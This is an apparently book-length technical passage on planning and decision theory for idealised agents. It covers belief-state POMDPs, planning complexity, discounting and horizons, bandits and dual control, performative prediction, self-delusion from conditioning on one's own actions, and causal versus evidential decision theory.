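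Hutter considers an agent with a video camera that exchanges about 2¹⁶ bits with its environment per cycle. Over a lifetime of 2³² cycles, it could experience only a tiny part of the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept, and even individual percepts would usually occur only once. Grouping similar histories would help, but Hutter sees no obvious measure of similarity that works for every environment. These difficulties affect only the amount of calculation for an agent that knows μ, but an agent that has to learn μ has a further problem because many learning methods for MDPs rely on visiting each state repeatedly.

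### Hidden states

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is more general than an MDP but less general than an arbitrary environment. Its states follow fixed transition probabilities, as in an MDP, but the agent receives only percepts whose probabilities depend on the state. For example, a doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease.

The agent can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, instead of storing the whole history. After each action and percept, it applies the action's transition probabilities, then uses the percept to reweight the states by Bayes' rule, as with the two coins in the bag.

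Suppose the two rooms look alike, and the good one gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its average reward is still 5. On entering a room, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to being in the good one. A first reward of 0 lowers this to 1/3, because a 0 is twice as likely in the bad room. A second 0 lowers it to 1/5, but a single 10 would raise it to 1. If there were a door back to the hall, the agent's decision to use it would depend only on this probability and the number of cycles left.

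Boutilier, Dean and Hanks trace this method to work by Åström in 1965 and by Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. The agent always knows its own belief state, so a POMDP can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are belief states. The Bellman equations apply again, and the value of an action depends on both its reward and what it is likely to reveal. But even two hidden states give infinitely many belief states, since the probability of the good room can be any number between 0 and 1.

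A planner can also use belief states when a parameter is unknown. In Bellman and Kalaba's control problem, the chance of a push is fixed but unknown, so the planner can treat it as a hidden state that never changes. The controller's counts of past 1s and 0s then specify its belief state.

### How hard planning is

Complexity theory classifies problems, including that of finding the best policy, by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, up to a constant factor. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and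 is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis determined the complexity classes of several kinds of planning problems. In 1999, Madani, Condon and Hanks added the result for planning over an infinite horizon with hidden states.

| What the agent observes | Horizon | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
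| The state, with no chance involved | Finite or infinite | Very fast on parallel computers |
| The state, with chance involved | Finite or infinite | P-complete |
| Nothing | Finite | NP-complete |
| Percepts that partly reveal the state | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Percepts that partly reveal the state | Infinite, with discounting | Undecidable |

P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but dividing the work among many processors probably cannot speed them up much. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that when states are hidden, even unlimited calculation in advance would most likely not allow an agent to follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe the finite problem as exponentially hard, which is a stronger claim than PSPACE-completeness because a PSPACE-complete problem would still have a polynomial-time algorithm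 if P and PSPACE were equal.

When rewards are discounted, an algorithm can always find an approximately optimal policy. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks therefore cannot be right, in this case, to report that even this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. Leike proves that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and values are scaled to the same range, ignoring all rewards from cycle m onwards changes a policy's value by at most the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those cycles. A planner can therefore get within 0.01 of the best value by choosing m so that this share is below 0.01 and then searching the resulting finite tree. This search always ends, though it may take impossibly long.

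These classes measure difficulty relative to the length of the problem's description. Listing every state takes a long description, but 30 yes-or-no features can define about a billion states. Planning from such short descriptions is harder relative to their length, and it is PSPACE-complete even without chance or observations. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) places finite-horizon problems in classes that range from logarithmic to exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and the representation.

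The theory of ordinary MDPs advanced in November 2026. The values of a discounted MDP are the smallest numbers V(s) that are at least as large as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every action. Finding them is a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, earlier polynomial-time algorithms for general linear programs could need more arithmetic operations when the numbers had more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the bound on its number of operations does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. It therefore solves MDPs in strongly polynomial time for any discount factor, whereas earlier strongly polynomial methods required a fixed one. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*,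 also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games of chance in which both players see everything, where the environment includes an opponent.

### How far ahead to look

The two-room example showed that the best action can change with the horizon. An agent with a known lifetime of m cycles can add up the rewards until cycle m, but usually nobody knows the lifetime in advance. Hutter remarks that people often decide how long to let an agent run based on how good its results are.

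One alternative is a moving horizon, where the agent always counts the next h rewards. This can make the agent postpone a better action forever. Suppose that A still gives a reward of 1, while B starts a job that gives 0 in the first cycle, 6 in the second and 0 in a third cycle of rest, after which the agent can choose again. With h = 3, starting the job now gives a total of 6. Taking A first and starting the job in the next cycle gives 1 + 0 + 6 = 7, because the cycle of rest falls outside the horizon. The agent therefore takes A, and because it faces the same comparison in every later cycle, it never starts the job. It receives 1 per cycle, although repeating the job would give an average of 2.

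The agent never carries out its plan because the weights change over time. At first it gives the fourth cycle's reward no weight, and one cycle later it gives that reward full weight. Leike's discount functions avoid this by assigning each cycle k a weight γₖ that doesn't depend on when the agent plans. He calls this property time consistency.

Geometric discounting, with γₖ = γᵏ, is the most common choice. One can interpret γ as the probability of surviving each cycle. In the original two-room example, choosing A forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and choosing B is worth 2.5γ/(1 − γ). B is therefore better when γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.3 the values are 1.43 for A and 1.07 for B, while at γ = 0.9 they are 10 and 22.5.

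Leike measures an agent's farsightedness by its effective horizon, the number of cycles that contain all but a small share of the remaining weight. If that share is 1 per cent, the horizon is 44 cycles at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, regardless of the agent's age. Hutter objects that any such γ introduces an arbitrary time scale.

With weights of 1/k², the effective horizon grows with age instead. At cycle 100, about half the remaining weight lies in the next 100 cycles, and at cycle 1,000, about half lies in the next 1,000. Hutter finds this fairly natural, since people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. For his own theory, he prefers weights of 2^(−K(k)), which make the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

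Without discounting or a time limit, even an agent that knows everything about its environment can end up with no reward. In Hutter's example, √l days of uninterrupted work earn l days of holiday, and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, while work gives none. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best policy is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating 2 days of work with 4 days of holiday would give a total of 72. But an agent that lives forever can always gain by working one more day before its holiday, because the holiday it earns grows with the square of the time worked, so it never stops working and its total reward is 0.

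Maximising the average reward per cycle over an infinite lifetime does not solve the problem either. In many environments, nothing the agent does in its first million cycles affects that average, so all behaviour during those cycles counts as equally good. In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove to be a minor detail or a central question.

### What the agent must already have

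Every calculation so far has used the correct μ. In the two-room example with ten cycles left, B is the best action only if the probability of the good room is above 2/9. If the true probability is 0.1 but the agent believes it is 0.5, it chooses B, which has an expected total reward of 4.5, whereas choosing A every time would earn 10. The agent may discover its error when it enters the bad room, but it cannot go back.

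The agent must also receive a reward in every percept, and decision theory does not determine what to reward. Leike suggests that a robot's rewards could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as μ is a full probability distribution. If μ is a semimeasure, adding a constant can change the best action, because the agent no longer receives the constant once percepts stop.

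To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, Leike assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum. He also assumes that the agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program, but a robot is part of the world it acts on, which can damage or alter the computer that chooses its actions.

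## What changes when outputs affect what happens next

Solomonoff's forecaster never plans ahead, while AIμ considers every later action before it chooses the present one. Two cases lie between them. In the first, a gambler earns rewards by betting on a sequence that her bets cannot influence. In the second, a player chooses which of two coins to toss. Her choice doesn't change either coin, but she sees only the one she tosses. Comparing forecasting, betting, choosing a coin, and altering the coins, in that order, shows what makes planning necessary.

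### Forecasting a coin and betting on it

Suppose someone tosses a coin once per round. Before each toss, a forecaster announces a probability of heads, and a gambler guesses heads or tails and receives a reward of 1 if she is right. The coin's chance of landing heads may vary and may depend on earlier results, but neither the forecaster nor the gambler can influence it.

The gambler wants the largest total reward over m tosses, so AIμ's formula applies to her. Let h be the results so far, x the next result and a her bet. Because bets do not affect the coin, the formula becomes

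V*(h) = maxₐ Σₓ μ(x | h) · [r(a, x) + V*(h x)].

The bet no longer appears in μ. Past bets no longer appear in V* either, by the same backward argument that reduced histories to states in an MDP. The sum therefore splits in two:

V*(h) = maxₐ [Σₓ μ(x | h) · r(a, x)] + Σₓ μ(x | h) · V*(h x).

The second sum is the same for every bet, so it cannot affect the choice. The bet with the smallest expected loss on the next toss is therefore also the best one, however many tosses follow.

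Hutter gives two conditions for this result. The probabilities must not depend on the actions, and the loss in each cycle must not depend on earlier actions. The stakes may still change with time or with earlier results.

The condition on losses matters even when nobody can influence the coin. Suppose heads has probability 0.6 on the first toss and 0.1 on the second, and the gambler pays a fee of 0.5 if she changes her bet. Betting on tails both times gives an expected total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Betting on heads first gives her a better chance on the first toss, but an expected total of at most 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0.

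The derivation also works for a gambler who doesn't know the probabilities μ and uses her own mixture instead, because she sees every result whatever she bets.

### Choosing which coin to toss

Now the player has two coins and tosses one of them each round, earning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The known coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The unknown coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, so tossing it once reveals which.

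With one round to play, the known coin is better, because it pays 0.6 on average and the unknown coin pays 0.5. With two rounds, tossing the known coin twice pays 1.2 on average. If the player tries the unknown coin first, half the time it pays 1 and she tosses it again for another 1. Otherwise it pays 0 and she switches to the known coin. Her expected total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3.

| Rounds | Known coin every time | Unknown coin first, then the better coin |
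|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

The value of information is the increase in expected reward from seeing it before deciding. In the second of two rounds, a player who knows which kind of coin she has expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, while a player who does not know expects 0.6, so the information is worth 0.2. Getting it lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.1, the difference between the two coins' average payoffs in that round.

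Trying the unknown coin first is exploration. The alternative, exploitation, is choosing the action that looks best on current information. A player who only exploited would toss the known coin forever and never find out whether the unknown coin was better.

Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins showed that the player can assess each arm without considering what the others offer, provided that the arms are independent, arms do not change while unplayed, and rewards are discounted geometrically. Each arm gets an index, which is the fixed reward per round that would make the player indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the fixed reward later. The best policy is to play the arm with the highest index in each round.

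For a coin that has two heads with probability p and two tails otherwise, the index λ satisfies

λ/(1 − γ) = p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · γλ/(1 − γ), so λ = p/(1 − (1 − p)γ).

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the index is 0.91, well above the known coin's 0.6. Even a coin with p = 0.2 has an index of 0.71, so the player should try it before settling for the known coin, although it pays only a third as much on average. When γ is below 1/3, the future counts for too little to make the coin with p = 0.5 worth trying.

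One toss of an ordinary bent coin reveals much less. For bandits without discounting, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that does well whatever the biases must keep trying the inferior arms, with the number of tries growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Choices that alter the coins

Suppose the player has only the known coin, but she can spend a round filing it, which earns nothing and raises its chance of heads from 0.6 to 0.9. Over n rounds, her expected total is 0.6n if she tosses every time and 0.9(n − 1) if she files first. The totals are equal for three rounds, but for ten rounds she expects 6.0 without filing and 8.1 with it. She learns nothing by filing and does it only to change the coin.

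Actions can also take options away. Suppose tossing the unknown coin means giving up the known one for good. Tossing the unknown coin first in a two-round game then gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, less than the 1.2 from the known coin. The first toss reveals as much as before, but that information is now worth 0 instead of 0.2 because the player has no decision left to use it in.

An action can therefore affect the world, the agent's information, or both.

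| | Same information whatever the action | Information depends on the action |
|---|---|---|
| World unchanged | Betting on someone else's coin | Choosing which of two coins to toss |
| World changed | Filing a coin whose behaviour is known | Testing a drug on a patient |

Bellman and Kalaba's controller belongs in the bottom left cell because its corrections move the system, but it can count the random pushes whichever corrections it makes. If the strength of its corrections were unknown, the controller would have to make some corrections to measure it, and the problem would belong in the bottom right cell.

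In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, coined the term "dual control" for problems in which the controller must direct a system and investigate it at the same time. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar car who taps the brakes before a steep descent slows the car and learns how well the brakes work. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best compromise between directing and investigating. The calculation is often impractical, so engineers have developed approximate methods.

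An agent that knows μ and sees the complete state in each percept gains nothing by choosing actions for the information they provide. Suppose such an agent is in state s and is offered a report about the past or present. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on s and the next action, so the report would not change them. The best action and its value would also stay the same, so the report would be worth 0. Knowing the next coin toss in advance would be valuable, but no report about the past or present can reveal it.

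Knowing μ is not enough if part of the state is hidden, as with the two rooms that looked alike. The unknown coin is another hidden state, so the player can plan with belief states. In the two-round game, the value of tossing the unknown coin first is then the sum of three amounts:

0.5 (expected reward now) + 0.6 (second round without learning) + 0.2 (value of information) = 1.3.

An agent that solves the Bellman equations for belief states therefore explores when exploring is worth the cost, without any separate reward for curiosity.

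### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecaster in the first step could not influence the coin, but a published forecast can change the event it is about. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and make it busy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning and called such predictions performative.

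Let R(p) be the probability of the event when the published forecast is p. A forecast p is self-consistent, or performatively stable, if R(p) = p. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest expected loss when each forecast's loss is calculated using the event probability R(p) that results from publishing it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, let the chance of heads be 0.6 + 0.3 × (p − 0.5), where p is the forecast chance of heads. The only self-consistent forecast is about 64.3 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.230. A forecast of 75 per cent is inaccurate, because it raises the chance of heads to only 67.5 per cent. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.225, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

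Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce the loss. Learning fits the forecast to the data as they are, and steering changes the data to make them easier to forecast. The gambler's method does not allow for steering, because she works out the probabilities before she picks the best bet. It fails here even with a single toss to predict, because the probabilities depend on her choice.

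Results collected under a forecast of 64.3 per cent can confirm that the forecast is self-consistent, but not that 75 per cent would have done better. A forecaster who does not know R may have to publish other forecasts to find out. Perdomo and colleagues point out that one can recast any such problem as a bandit problem, with each possible forecast as an arm, or as a more general reinforcement learning problem.

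### When a self-consistent forecast exists

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a public forecast can come true if R is continuous. For a single probability, the proof uses only the intermediate value theorem. The difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Since R is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

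If the probability of an event jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that equals the probability it produces. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain when the forecast is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise. A forecaster who sets each new forecast to match the last outcome then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Choosing the forecast at random can avoid this problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient algorithm can always find randomised forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even if R jumps. The forecasts can match both overall and within many groups of cases at once.

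These forecasts can be very uninformative. Perdomo gives the example of an event whose probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses between 1/2 and a number just above it with equal probability is right on average, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25. No fixed forecast has a larger error, and announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01.

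A self-consistent forecast is unique if the event reacts weakly enough to the forecast. For a single probability, this holds if any change in the forecast changes R by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. Repeated correction then converges to the self-consistent forecast. In the coin example, the fraction is 0.3, and a forecast of 50 per cent is corrected to 60, 63 and then 63.9 per cent, approaching 64.3 per cent.

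Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for predictive models with many parameters. Repeatedly retraining the model on data it has influenced converges if the data's sensitivity to the model, multiplied by a number that depends on the shape of the loss function, is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the product exceeds 1 by even a tiny amount, finding a stable model to high precision can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

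### Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example,

R(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which makes forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent self-consistent.

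| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

All three self-consistent forecasts are true once published, so checking them against the outcomes cannot show which one the newspaper should have chosen. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent score better on squared error than 60, but they score the same as each other, even though the bank is probably safe under one and will probably fail under the other. A newspaper free to publish any number would get the best score by announcing that a run is certain, because this makes the outcome most predictable.

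Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, as long as the report cannot affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, some events have exactly one self-consistent forecast but a different forecast scores better. They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic score. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted from it.

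For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make this discrepancy arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event. The stakes must be vastly higher at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. Even the specially designed rules favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so they still reward the forecaster for bringing about one outcome over another.

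A forecaster can avoid steering the outcome by repeatedly treating the latest probability of a run as fixed and making it the next forecast. In the bank example, this leads to 10 per cent from any starting forecast below 60 per cent and to 90 per cent from any above it, so the starting point decides whether the bank probably survives. To choose 10 per cent because bank runs are harmful, the forecaster would need a preference about the outcome itself, which a reward for accuracy alone does not provide.

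## Whether an agent's own actions count as evidence

An agent chooses its own actions, so they may give it no evidence about the world. Its history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, is a sequence of actions and percepts, and Solomonoff's predictor can continue any sequence. Given the whole history, the predictor could act by imitating, making whatever move it expects to come next. It could also plan, forecasting the percepts that would follow each action and choosing the action with the best forecast. Either way, it would treat its own actions as evidence, reweighing its hypotheses after each action as well as after each percept.

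### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize, which gives a reward of +1, and the other holds a frog, which gives a reward of −1. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box opened and e the percept. A model of the expert can predict him well without θ as an input. Before he moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When he opens box 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of θ = 1 to 1, because he opens box 1 only when it has the prize. The model then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and this prediction is always correct.

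Suppose the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it again infers that θ = 1 and assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. The correct probability is 1/2 in either case, because a random pick provides no evidence about where the prize is.

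Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It can lead to bad decisions as well as bad forecasts. Suppose the agent could leave with a sure reward of 0.5. It should leave, because opening a box gives 0 on average, but the deluded agent stays because it values opening a box at 1.

The mistake comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. An agent that conditions on its action calculates

P(θ | a, e) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(e | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′) · P(e | θ′, a),

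whereas the correct posterior is

P(θ | do(a), e) = P(θ) · P(e | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · P(e | θ′, a).

Both sums run over the possible arrangements θ′. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. The calculation should include it when the expert chooses the box, but not when the agent picks at random.

| The agent opens box 1 | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
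|---|---|---|
| Before looking inside, with P(a \| θ) | 1 | 0 |
| Before looking inside, without P(a \| θ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After finding a frog, with P(a \| θ) | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| After finding a frog, without P(a \| θ) | 0 | 1 |

Half the time the agent finds a frog, which it had considered impossible. The formula with P(a | θ) then divides 0 by 0. Without that factor, the agent learns from what it finds in the box but not from having opened it.

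The problem remains even if the expert makes mistakes. Suppose he opens the right box 90 per cent of the time, and an imitator chooses repeatedly between the same two boxes without ever seeing what is inside. If its first random choice is box 1, its probability that box 1 is the right one rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It then chooses box 1 again with probability 0.82, and a second such choice raises its probability that box 1 is right to 0.99. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot with the same fault. A customer corrects its claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, but it soon repeats the claim because it treated its own statement as evidence about the menu.

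An imitator can avoid this by updating only on percepts. In each cycle, it draws an arrangement θ at random from its current posterior and does what the expert would do if θ were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means that someone sets a variable to the value a from outside, instead of observing that it has this value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Causal Machine Learning* with Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, and both affect how slippery the pavement is.

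Suppose half the days fall in a dry season, when it rains on 10 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent. In the wet season, it rains on 60 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 20 per cent. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, so her probability of rain falls from 35 to 20 per cent. If she turns the sprinkler on herself, her probability of rain stays at 35 per cent, because her own action is not evidence about the season.

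To calculate the effect of an intervention, one writes the joint distribution as a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. One then deletes the factor for the variable being set and substitutes the chosen value into the remaining factors. For the boxes, the product is P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(e | θ, a), and the intervention deletes P(a | θ).

This rule requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the player chooses first, and an assistant then puts the prize in the chosen box. As with the expert, the records would show box 1 with a prize half the time, box 2 with a prize half the time, and never a frog. But a random choice would now lead to the prize every time, so the forecast of 1 would be correct. Records of play alone, however many, do not show which case holds, so a predictor that learns only the probabilities of whole sequences cannot determine whether to keep P(a |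 θ).

Conditioning and intervening give the same forecast if the agent sees θ before it acts, because the action then adds no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations, which often identify the task, can limit the delusion in practice.

### Actions as inputs

AIXI avoids the delusion because its hypotheses, like the known environment μ, assign no probabilities to its actions. Actions are inputs, and a hypothesis specifies only a distribution over percepts for each sequence of actions. In the boxes example, "the prize is in box 1" is a complete hypothesis even though it does not specify which box anyone will open.

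After action a and percept e, the weight of hypothesis ν becomes

w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a).

This has the same form as the posterior with do(a), with no factor for the probability of the action. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers routinely treat actions this way, and so get the right posterior without mentioning causes.

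The formal name for such a hypothesis is a chronological conditional semimeasure. Leike and Hutter write it as ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), meaning the probability of receiving percepts e₁…eₜ when taking actions a₁…aₜ. It is conditional because it gives every infinite sequence of actions its own semimeasure over percepts, and chronological because later actions cannot affect earlier percepts.

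Despite the name, ν is not a joint distribution conditioned on the actions. Consider an environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. For a single cycle, ν(0 ‖ 0) = 1 and ν(1 ‖ 1) = 1. A joint distribution over actions and percepts would sum to 1, but these values sum to 2, and after t cycles the total is 2ᵗ.

Combining ν with a policy gives a joint distribution over actions and percepts, but conditioning that distribution on all the actions does not always recover ν. Suppose the first percept, e₁, is a fair coin toss that no action affects, and the agent's second action, a₂, copies it. In the joint distribution, the probability of e₁ = 1 given a₂ = 1 is 1, because a₂ always equals e₁. But ν(e₁ = 1 ‖ a₁a₂) is 1/2 for every a₂, because the environment produces e₁ before it receives a₂.

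### An AIXI that also predicts its actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that feeds the whole history, including its own actions, to Solomonoff's predictor. This agent, joint AIXI, uses the predictor to forecast each percept from the history and the latest action, and plans with these forecasts. It does not imitate, because it picks the best action rather than the most likely one. But the weight of each hypothesis depends on how well it predicted the actions as well as the percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but had not proved it.

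Wyeth and Hutter test the forecasts on the environment that copies each action. AIXI's mixture learns this environment whatever the agent does. The copying hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the correct percepts, so Hutter's two-line proof for deterministic sequences applies.

This argument fails for the joint predictor, because its hypotheses must account for the actions as well as the percepts. If no program can predict the actions, no hypothesis in the class gives the whole history a high probability. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some action sequences, the probability the joint predictor gives to the copied percept does not converge to 1. The product of these probabilities falls to 0, so the joint predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

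Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff preferred, fixes this case. Wyeth and Hutter show that in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches 1 as long as the percepts continue. The probability missing from the original forecasts therefore goes to the possibility that the sequence stops, not to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work for random environments as well, but the question is still open.

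These results do not show that joint AIXI acts badly. In the proof, an adversary chooses harmful action sequences that no program can generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments, and that the difficulty of proving anything about it supports Hutter's decision to treat actions as inputs.

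They also describe a compromise that forecasts percepts using the joint hypotheses but weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint predictor's.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether one should treat one's own choice as evidence. Causal decision theory says no and evidential decision theory says yes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two rules side by side. Let s be a hidden state that the action cannot affect, and r(e) the reward in percept e. The value of action a is

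Σₛ P(s) · Σₑ P(e | s, a) · r(e) in causal decision theory, and

Σₛ P(s | a) · Σₑ P(e | s, a) · r(e) in evidential decision theory.

The rules differ only in the probability they give the hidden state, P(s) or P(s | a).

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If their choices differ, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. In the twin version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program, and the agent knows this. The hidden state is the twin's choice.

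| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, if the twin cooperates with probability q | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |
| Evidential, with an exact copy | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Evidential, if the twin chooses alike with probability c | 2c | 3 − 2c | Cooperate if c is above 3/4 |

Under the causal rule, q is the same whatever the agent does, so defecting is always better by 1. Under the evidential rule, an agent that considers defecting must expect its copy to defect too.

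According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the argument for the causal rule is that a decision should aim at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates, but it doesn't cause the twin to cooperate because the players are isolated. The obvious objection is that two twins who follow the evidential rule receive 2 each, while two who follow the causal rule receive only 1 each.

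The same objection arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one, and has otherwise left the closed box empty. The evidential rule recommends taking only the closed box, and the causal rule recommends taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate, beforehand, a disposition to take one box, even though taking both remains the rational act. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

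The evidential rule does worse in other cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts ill and also fond of cats. Suppose petting a kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10, and that 30 per cent of people who pet kittens have it, against 10 per cent of those who don't. The evidential rule values petting at 1 − 3 = −2 and refraining at −1, so it recommends leaving the kitten alone. But petting does not cause the infection, so an agent that refrains only misses the pleasure of petting. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much reward it earns, and on that standard they conclude that neither the evidential nor the causal rule is the final answer.

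### Evidence over several cycles

When an agent makes several decisions, the evidential rule has two versions, because the agent can condition on its next action alone or on its entire future policy. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before the agent meets any kitten. If the agent conditions on its whole policy, its plan to refuse kittens is already evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. It pays for the doctor if it conditions only on its next action. The causal rule has only one version, because future interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

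Both rules have awkward consequences over time. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the closed box before choosing. An evidential agent refuses to look, even for free, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. But Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that a choice the causal rule treats as uninformative can become relevant evidence for later decisions. One can therefore construct a series of choices in which a causal agent is certain to lose.

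The causal rule also depends on how one describes the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that one can move the uncertainty about s into the environment's randomness without changing the probability of any action or percept given the history so far. The hidden state is then certain, so P(s) equals P(s | a) and the causal agent behaves like an evidential agent that conditions on its next action. They leave open how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. The boxes raised the same difficulty, since the records did not establish whether the choice or the arrangement came first.

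### Agents that predict themselves

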